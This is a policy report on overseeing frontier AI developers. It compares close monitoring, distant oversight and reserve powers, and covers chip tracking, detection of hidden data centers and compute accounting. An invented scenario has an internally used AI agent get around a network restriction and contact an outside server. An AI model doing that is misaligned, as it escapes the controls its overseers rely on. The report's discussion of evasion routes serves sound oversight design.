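# Intensive versus light-touch oversight of frontier AI developers

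## Three ways to oversee an AI developer

Governments and other outside bodies oversee frontier AI developers by finding out what they are building and using, and by stepping in when they find a danger. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Some proposals would put overseers inside these companies and their data centers. Others would rely on what the companies report, and still others would give a government powers to use only after something has gone wrong.

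The word "frontier" has two senses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating such models, used it for highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* instead defines it by comparison with the best models of the day. A model can fit the first sense but not the second, since one that led the field two years ago has lost its rank but can still do whatever harm it could do then. Rank is easier to apply to a company because nobody has to show first that its model is dangerous.

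The 2023 proposal based its case for some kind of oversight on three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities are hard to contain once they exist. It therefore called for registration and reporting so that regulators could see some of what developers were doing, but it left open how closely regulators need to look.

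### How a model comes into use

Developers build a model by training it, which means using software to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to produce text, code or actions. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that specialized chips in data centers supply.

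A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and the number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Data centers use chips of different speeds, so analysts compare the centers' capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

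A rough calculation connects the two units. Suppose a developer has 30,000 H100-equivalents and each sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then:

30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

With half the chips, the run would take twice as long but use the same total number of operations, so legislators who want to set a size threshold tend to count operations rather than chips or days. The result also fits the scale considered in a 2025 study of verification (checking claims about AI activity against evidence). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Activity of that size is physical and hard to hide completely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute is countable and that few companies have enough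 of it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

After training, a model is deployed, meaning it is put into use. In public deployment, customers use it through an app or a paid connection, or download it. In internal deployment, the developer uses it for its own work, such as writing software or running experiments for the next model. Internal deployment often begins before public release, and this period is awkward for an overseer because the finished model is already in use, perhaps with wide permissions on the company's own systems, but no customer or outside researcher has seen it.

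### Where the overseer stands

Close monitoring is frequent or continuous checking at the developer itself. Oversight from a distance relies on reports, incident notices, whistleblowers and records that others hold, without standing access to the developer. Reserve powers are the authority and staff that a government keeps ready to inspect, suspend or respond if a specified event occurs.

| | Close monitoring | Oversight from a distance | Reserve powers |
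|---|---|---|---|
| Where the overseer stands | In the data center, on the chips or inside the company | Outside, receiving reports and records | Outside, with staff and legal authority ready |
| How often it looks | Continuously or at short intervals | On fixed dates, and whenever a notice or complaint arrives | After the trigger |
| What it can see | Chip activity, logs, internal documents, staff, sometimes the model itself | What the developer, its employees or its suppliers pass on | Little before the trigger; afterwards, whatever the law opens to inspection |
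| How soon it can act | Within hours or days, if it has authority to act | After the report has arrived and someone has read it, and only with powers from elsewhere | Quickly once the trigger occurs, and not before |

"At the source" can mean several different places. Baker and colleagues describe security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record power use. They also describe interviews with staff, which need no new technology. The hardware methods are less ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a list of open problems.

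Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* focuses more on the company than on the chips, and uses bank supervision as its model. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, question employees at every level, examine a new product before it goes on sale and require changes. The same access to an AI developer would let officials learn of a jump in capability that only the developer's staff know about, and see how the developer uses its own tools. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a developer with continuing access, would see similar things but might not have official powers.

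Wills defines supervision as the power to gather information combined with the discretion to act on it. An observer who can only gather information can do no more than warn. Wills's supervisors would also begin with regular reports and ask for more information where something worried them. In extreme cases they could revoke a license. A single agency may well use all three forms, so the columns of the table describe ways of working more than kinds of institution.

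### One model, three overseers

An invented case illustrates the forms of oversight. A developer starts the 96-day training run calculated above on 1 March and finishes on 5 June. For the six weeks before the public release on 17 July, its engineers use the model internally as an agent that carries out long tasks on the company's computers with little supervision. On 15 June, the agent gets around a network restriction and connects to a server outside the company. An engineer discovers this on 17 June.

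In the first case, the overseer is distant, and the law requires the developer to give notice of any very large training run, report a serious incident within fifteen days of discovering it, and publish a safety document at release. In March this overseer knows from the developer's notice that a run has begun, but it cannot tell whether the stated size is right. If a half-trained version does surprisingly well on a test of hacking skill in April, the overseer does not hear of it. It also hears nothing on 5 June, when internal use starts, because none of these rules covers that step. The incident report can arrive as late as 2 July, seventeen days after the event, and only if the engineer told a manager and the manager judged the matter serious enough. An employee who contacts the authorities directly could shorten the wait. In July the overseer reads the safety document at the same time as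 everyone else.

A close monitor has more evidence from the start. In March it can compare the declared run with the data center's power use and question the people in charge. It sees the April test result at about the same time as the developer. By 5 June it has a list of the tasks and permissions the developer plans to give the model, and on 16 June, say, software that scans the agent's logs flags the outside connection. When the safety document comes out, the monitor can check it against four and a half months of its own notes. But the monitor can only check what it has access to. If the developer had run the agent on rented machines in another data center without telling the monitor, the logs it receives would show nothing unusual.

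An agency with only reserve powers has no grounds to inspect anything until it receives a report that a model has escaped its restrictions. In the spring no report has arrived, and the agency may know only from a public register that the developer exists. When the report comes on 2 July, the agency has investigators on call and an order drafted, and by 3 July it has suspended internal use of the model. The developer may have repaired the fault weeks earlier, but until July nobody outside the company could know whether it had.

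Response time, the time from the start of a dangerous event to an effective stop, makes the comparison more exact:

response time = detection + decision + execution

The agency that depends on the incident report takes seventeen days to detect the event and one more to decide on a stop and carry it out, for a total of eighteen. A close monitor with the same powers takes two days, one to detect the event and one to decide and act. The sixteen-day difference comes entirely from detection. A distant overseer with no reserve powers also takes seventeen days to detect the event, but the stop has no set date because the overseer must first persuade a court, a minister or a legislature to act. In this example, close monitoring shortens detection, and reserve powers shorten decision and execution. The numbers of days are invented, and a strict 24-hour reporting rule would close much of the gap if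 the developer noticed the event and obeyed the rule.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have considered a similar choice in how the US Congress oversees the federal agencies that carry out its laws. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the usual terms for it in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes "fire alarm" oversight as beginning when something has gone really wrong in the executive branch, usually with news coverage.

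Congress seemed to do little patrolling, but McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a legislature that waits for alarms has not given up its duty to oversee. As Cameron and Gordon (2021) summarize the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, administrative procedures let private interests tell Congress when an agency departs from what Congress wants. Those who raise the alarm, whom Cameron and Gordon call sentinels, gather the information at their own expense, so Congress receives it free or nearly free. A patrol costs money even when it finds nothing. The prospect of an alarm may also keep an agency in line before anyone complains.

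Later work was less reassuring. When Lupia and McCubbins published *Learning from Oversight* (1994), scholars still disagreed over whether legislators who delegate to expert agencies have in effect abdicated. Cameron and Gordon review two models in which the sentinel is the weak point. In Prendergast's 2003 model, an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but never when it grants one they should not have had, so overseers receive accurate alarms about wrongful refusals and none about wrongful grants. In a 2014 model by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, a judge with extreme views sends a higher court so many signals about minor deviations that the court ignores them.

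Both problems also arise with AI, though the first takes a different form. Congress could rely on outsiders with a grievance to raise the alarm. A publicly deployed model also has such outsiders, such as customers, security researchers, and victims of a fraud or a hack. During the six weeks of internal use in the example, there are none unless the agent harms someone outside the company and the victim traces the harm to its source. Otherwise, the alarm has to come from the developer, which has commercial reasons to say nothing, or from an employee, who risks a career by speaking. The argument that relying on alarms takes an overseer little effort is therefore weakest for internal deployment.

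Oversight can also fail because an agency receives too many reports about trivial faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a narrow initial definition of the events that developers must report, because a broad one would bring in so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find.

Even a true alarm is of little use if others can't check it. In their analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's accusation can inform voters well only when voters can verify it with almost no effort; otherwise opponents dismiss it as fake. An employee's claim that a model broke its restrictions inside a private data center is hard to verify from outside, so someone has to be able to go in and look at the logs.

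Reserve powers fill this gap. Congress could wait for alarms partly because its powers to make laws and grant money already gave it strong ways to respond. Brookings counts these powers among the foundations of congressional oversight. A new AI agency has no such means of responding unless a statute provides them. The FRONTIER Act would give a power of this sort to the Secretary of Commerce, who would still have to learn of a risk from somebody before using it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk."

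### The position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI, so states are passing their own laws, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The administration has favored voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Tam also lists state laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, not all of which are in effect yet. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, which changed the prospects for federal legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws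 stand, but she had not released the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act already gives the European Commission enforcement powers over the providers of general-purpose models.

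## Why no single checkpoint covers all AI activity

A statute can give an agency powers over frontier developers without settling where the agency should look. AI activity happens in stages. A factory makes chips, a vendor sells them, and the buyer installs them in a data center, often to rent them out. A developer then trains a model on the chips, and people use the model. At the stages nearest the factory, an overseer has only a few firms to watch but can't tell what a new chip will compute. At later stages, the overseer can observe the activity itself but has far more places to watch.

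Coverage is the share of the risky activity that takes place where the overseer can see it:

coverage = risky activity in view ÷ all risky activity

How much a checkpoint covers depends on which activity the overseer is worried about. An agency that inspects every large training run in a country still sees none of the frauds that criminals commit with downloaded models. A high coverage percentage can also mislead, because anyone with something to hide will prefer the activity that isn't inspected.

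A second checkpoint helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. Suppose that sales records and cloud companies' customer records each account for 80% of chips. If their gaps were unrelated, only 4% of chips (0.2 × 0.2) would be missing from both. But a smuggled chip is likely to be missing from both. In the worst case, the two sets of records miss the same chips, and 20% are still unaccounted for.

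### From the chip factory to the user

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep up. A manufacturer joins them in a step called advanced packaging. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies and packages the chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also name ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An overseer with access to these five companies could count nearly all new frontier AI chips.

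Some stages of chip production track AI activity more closely than others. The four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because makers of phones, PCs and network equipment also need them. By value, the same four took over 90% of packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. A count of wafers would therefore mostly cover parts for other products, while nearly every memory stack goes into an AI chip.

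The count also has to start early enough, because parts that leave the factory before it begins are missed unless someone finds them later. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls restricted such sales.

At the point of sale, the vendor knows who is buying chips and how many. Buyers are also fairly concentrated. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

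Epoch AI found that Google held the most AI computing power, mainly in TPUs, chips it designs itself. An overseer who tracked only Nvidia's orders would therefore miss most of Google's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which ships the TPUs, delivered about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used records of this kind to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden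 cluster.

The limit is loose. If each of those chips matched an H100, a million of them would provide more than half of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Nobody has suggested that they are all in one place, and a site that large would be very hard to hide. There are errors in the other direction too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. It also relies on revenue that vendors record when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and resells them.

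Epoch AI had traced 78% of the 20.2 million chips to their owners, but its search for large data centers had located the buildings that house only 15% of them. An overseer outside such a building can estimate its capacity from the cooling equipment and power supply, but needs checks inside to learn what the chips are computing. Often the occupant is also unknown. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that a perfect analysis of a data center can leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it."

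Rental contracts can show which developer is using a set of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A few cloud providers therefore know how many chips two of the leading developers have and when they have them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system that uses this knowledge, in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model and the cloud provider checks for the notice before providing the computing capacity.

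This works less well for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, which mostly use chips owned by their parent companies, so no outside provider is involved. Developers can also rent chips in another jurisdiction, which the board lists as a way around checks that depend on a chip's location. A US rule of November 2026 also addresses remote use of chips.

The developer is the first checkpoint where an overseer can learn what the compute is for. Epoch AI's median estimates of compute for five leading developers at the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between. These estimates are highly uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

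Watching only the five frontier developers would be manageable, but it would miss anyone who assembled a large cluster under another name. If a system tracked every chip, much of its effort would go toward monitoring work unrelated to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for instance, use a good deal of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content.

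Users are the last possible checkpoint, and OpenAI alone has around a billion of them. No agency could watch each of them, so in practice it would look for misuse in the developer's own records. Those records may not exist for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Finding a data center that nobody declared

Chip tracking covers new production, but 20 million chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore separate three tasks for an international agreement: monitoring chips in known facilities, ensuring that new chips go to such facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips is the most likely to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings.

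Cooling equipment reveals a data center, because nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. The table summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for three sizes of facility.

| Facility size | Continuous power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
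| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Very many commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building stands out in a satellite image. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the chillers that a hospital might have, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

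Electricity records would not reliably identify all AI activity either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even above 10 MW, a steady load doesn't by itself identify a data center, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much.

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the limit rests on a single analysis of public information. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but a more thorough search or an intelligence agency might find smaller facilities. Clymer's result above 10 MW also covers only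 images of real data centers. An agency scanning a whole country would need to know how many ordinary buildings the software flags by mistake, since someone has to investigate each one.

These findings assume that the owner is not trying to hide the facility. If an owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They did not investigate concealment fully and say that what it could achieve remains very uncertain. Satellite imagery is more useful combined with other evidence, such as sales records and reports from employees, because a site that escapes one method may show up in another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats imagery as one layer of verification among several.

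### How better algorithms shrink the target

Suppose that reaching a dangerous capability today takes 10^26 FLOP of training. A run of that size would take 96 days on 30,000 H100-equivalents, assuming, as in the earlier calculation, that each chip sustains 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second. With 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest facility that satellites reliably detect, it would take three times as long, about 290 days.

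If algorithms become six times more efficient, the same capability takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the facility finishes the run in about 48 days. The developer could instead keep the original 290 days and use about 1,700 chips, which would draw 1.7 MW, well below the size at which Clymer's software worked. Either way, the run would fall below a legal threshold of 10^26 operations.

Six times is one estimate of a single year's progress. It comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places the results of many tests on a single capability scale. The method assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

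C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). To find k, the study compared models of different sizes trained with the same recipe within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, and found an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

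Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly improvement. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly improvement of 4 times, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times. The study does not explain the difference. Its full range for yearly improvement is 1 to 50 times. At 1, the hidden facility never shrinks, and at 50, the 290-day run takes less than six days a year later.

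Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its author's best guess is 10. He thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including data generated by other models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Depending on how the author averages them, the yearly improvement is 16 or 60 times, and he expects about 20 for the following year. All of these figures depend on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by tuning a model to the test, so the compute needed for a given level of real capability may be falling more slowly than the figures suggest.

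*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It attributes 88% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, according to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16.

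If this holds in general, large developers benefit most from better algorithms, and someone with a small hidden cluster gains less than the headline rates suggest. But none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP are extrapolations, so the question remains open at the scales that matter for oversight.

The next table applies the main estimates to the 290-day run, one year later. It assumes each rate holds at this scale, which is doubtful for the reason just given.

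| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time on 10,000 H100s after one year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 times | 130 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (1 to 50) | 48 days (6 to 290) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 29 days (6 to 145) |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20 times (2 to 200) | 14 days (1 to 145) |

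An agency needs to know how long its detection methods will keep working. Suppose a capability today requires a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is hard to hide. Once efficiency gains cut that requirement tenfold, the cluster is near the limit of what satellites can detect. That takes a little over three years if efficiency doubles annually, about 15 months if it grows sixfold a year, and about nine months if it grows 20-fold. An agency that plans for annual doubling would lose sight of the activity more than two years earlier than expected if efficiency grew 20-fold a year.

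Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so leading developers still need enormous, conspicuous facilities. Older capabilities are harder to oversee because they can still do harm after they have become cheap to reproduce.

### What a watch on large training runs misses

Many proposals focus on the largest training runs because they are few and easy to define, but these runs are a modest part of what a developer does. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products, and that in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that continued in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

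The amount of compute used in a training run is also an unreliable guide to the resulting model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of tests. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes compute even less reliable as a guide. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed 3% of the compute. An overseer could therefore inspect the larger model's training run thoroughly without knowing that the smaller model exists.

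**Open-weight models.** Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and monitoring the developer doesn't show what those users do with it. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests; an earlier Epoch AI comparison had found three months. But public tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be closer to eight months.

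In its own tests of hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a similar measure, so the gap may not be closing steadily.

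The gap between Chinese and US models is wider on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. The model trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and could not complete the most difficult levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with anything the testers asked.

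The lag limits what supervision of the leading developers can achieve against misuse. The invented model in the earlier example was released on 17 July, so by AISI's range, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between mid-November and mid-February. Until then, the overseer can press the developer to refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers. After that, an attacker can use the open-weight model, whose safeguards are easy to remove. AISI concludes from its figures that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

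**Training over several sites.** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a developer could split a large training run across several facilities of, say, 5,000 chips each. Each facility would draw about 5 MW, half the smallest load Clymer's software could reliably detect, and might qualify for an exemption meant for small operators. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centers if there are no restrictions, so the problem mainly arises when someone is evading a ban. It is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. A register would still list the chips if their owner spread them over sites too small for a building search to find.

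Developers can use more compute to improve a model's answers after training has ended. For example, they can let the model reason longer before it replies, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Neither method changes the training record, so an overseer who judged the model by its training run would have no reason to reassess it.

Inference is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, excluding hardware improvements, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of advanced science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). At the central rate, a fixed stock of chips can do about ten times as much of this work after two years. Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor because the overseer has to know about every copy of the model. They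 suggest using strong security to keep the parameters inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely.

In the invented case, a developer's own agent got around a network restriction on 15 June and connected to an outside server. This could have happened even if every upstream check had worked, meaning that the vendor sold the chips lawfully, the data center was registered, the cloud provider knew its customer, and the developer gave notice of the training run. On 15 June the same chips were running inference, as on any other day, and their power use would look much the same whether the agent was fixing software or probing a stranger's network. Only someone who can read the agent's logs, or who hears from a person who has read them, can tell the difference. Monitoring chips and training runs therefore covers almost none of this risk.

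### Where upstream control is enough

Upstream control works best against dangers that require a great many chips at once, most clearly a new project to build a model beyond the current frontier. A government or company without a large stock of chips would have to buy them from one of a few vendors or rent them from one of a few cloud providers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking each new chip from fabrication to installation, and refusing transfers outside the system by default, would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under control. Governments could also halt production as a last resort, since so few plants exist. Secret factories are not a realistic workaround for the next several years because frontier chip plants are too large and complex to build covertly.

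Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge limits to that judgment. It concerns technical feasibility, not legal or commercial objections. It covers specialized AI chips but not the graphics cards in ordinary computers. It also assumes that each government applies the rules honestly at home, which rival states would want to check.

Upstream control can also limit the scale at which someone uses a model. A thief who copies a model's parameters but has only a few dozen chips can run far fewer copies than a developer with a million chips. Limiting chips therefore limits dangers that come from very large numbers of agents working at once, but it achieves very little if a single copy could do serious damage, for instance by helping one person plan an attack.

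For open-weight models, the benefit is mostly delay. An overseer who can see such a model being trained has a chance to test it or argue against its release. This depends on the developer being within the overseer's reach, and the leading open-weight models that AISI tested came from Chinese companies. Export controls on chips can lengthen the delay, but it is hard to say by how much, because a developer can also learn from a stronger model's outputs. The extra months help if software makers use them to fix the flaws that the new models can find.

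Chip tracking also has to begin while the dangerous activity still needs a large facility. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Each year of delay adds to the number of chips inspectors would have to find, while better algorithms reduce the number a violator needs.

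## Checking what a known data center is computing

An overseer that knows where a data center is and how many chips it holds still has to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into checking the work that the operator, the company running the data center, declares and looking for work that it leaves out. For the first, an outside verifier checks whether the declaration is true and whether the declared work follows the rules. For the second, it checks whether the operator has used any capacity for undeclared work. Each half has two parts, making four subgoals in total.

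| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | Example of a failure | Methods that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared work took place as declared | An operator declares a training run at a fifth of its true size | Rerunning a sample, network taps |
| 1B | The declared work follows the rules | An operator openly declares a deployment that lacks a required approval | Tests of the declared model on secured chips |
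| 2A | Declared data centers do no large undeclared work | Some of the chips train a model that the declaration omits | Compute accounting, network taps, power and current sensors |
| 2B | No undeclared data centers exist | The operator has a second site | Chip tracking, searches for undiscovered facilities |

If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration and a 20% chance of noticing undeclared work, an operator with something to hide will leave the work undeclared. The verifier then has roughly a 20% chance of catching it, so money spent raising the 95% to 99% would be wasted.

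A declaration detailed enough to check would include the model's parameters, the training data and code, and records of use. These are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a rival state would also want them. Much of the engineering therefore goes into letting a verifier check the declaration without leaving with a copy of the material.

### Counting the chips

In the simplest check, the operator gives the verifier a list of every AI chip's serial number and rack position, and inspectors compare randomly chosen racks with the list. They close the server enclosures with tamper-evident seals, which show damage if anyone opens an enclosure, and leave cameras running. On later visits, they examine a sample of the seals and some of the footage instead of counting everything again.

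The verifier gets a reliable capacity figure and learns the site's size and layout, but learns nothing about the models. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than a record of what the chips did. A hostile state might use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Inspectors could begin with existing seals and cameras, but a seal only reveals tampering afterwards. Enclosures that would stop a determined state from tampering still need design work.

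Arms control gives some idea of the inspectors' daily routine. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, and under it thirty US inspectors worked at the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia for thirteen years. The plant went on lawfully making other missiles. The inspectors watched its gates, measured outgoing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, and could X-ray some of the loads. Baker and colleagues note that host officials have for decades accompanied nuclear inspectors throughout their visits to make sure they are not spying or causing damage. Inspectors in a data center would need similar escorts, an agreed list of instruments, and a procedure for responding to a broken seal.

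The Votkinsk inspectors were looking for an object of known size that could leave only through a wide gate. A chip count gives only an upper limit on how much computing a data center did in a month, and it doesn't show what the computing was for.

### Adding up the compute

Compute accounting matches the declared workloads against the data center's total capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could apply to each customer:

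compute = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Under this proposal, providers would report each customer's total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to accredited auditors. Billing records would support the figures. Providers would also need to share information with one another, because a customer can rent from several.

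The same formula works for a whole data center. Take an invented site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilization for 30 days (about 2.59 million seconds):

10^15 × 0.40 × 2.59 million × 100,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The operator declares 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run, 3 × 10^25 for serving customers and 10^25 for experiments, a total of 10^26. About 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the total, is unexplained. A verifier might well accept a gap of that size, since training runs crash and restart, and the repeated work does not appear in any finished model.

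The calculation depends heavily on utilization. If true utilization was 45%, the site performed 1.17 × 10^26 operations, and the unexplained part grows to about 1.7 × 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about that much compute a year from now. An error of five percentage points in the utilization estimate could therefore hide a significant training run.

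Counting time avoids some of this difficulty. The site had 72 million chip-hours available in the month, and the verifier can ask which job occupied each of them. But the verifier then has to know how long each job should have taken, because a declared job that runs slower than necessary may be sharing its chips with undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best achievable utilization as an unsolved research problem.

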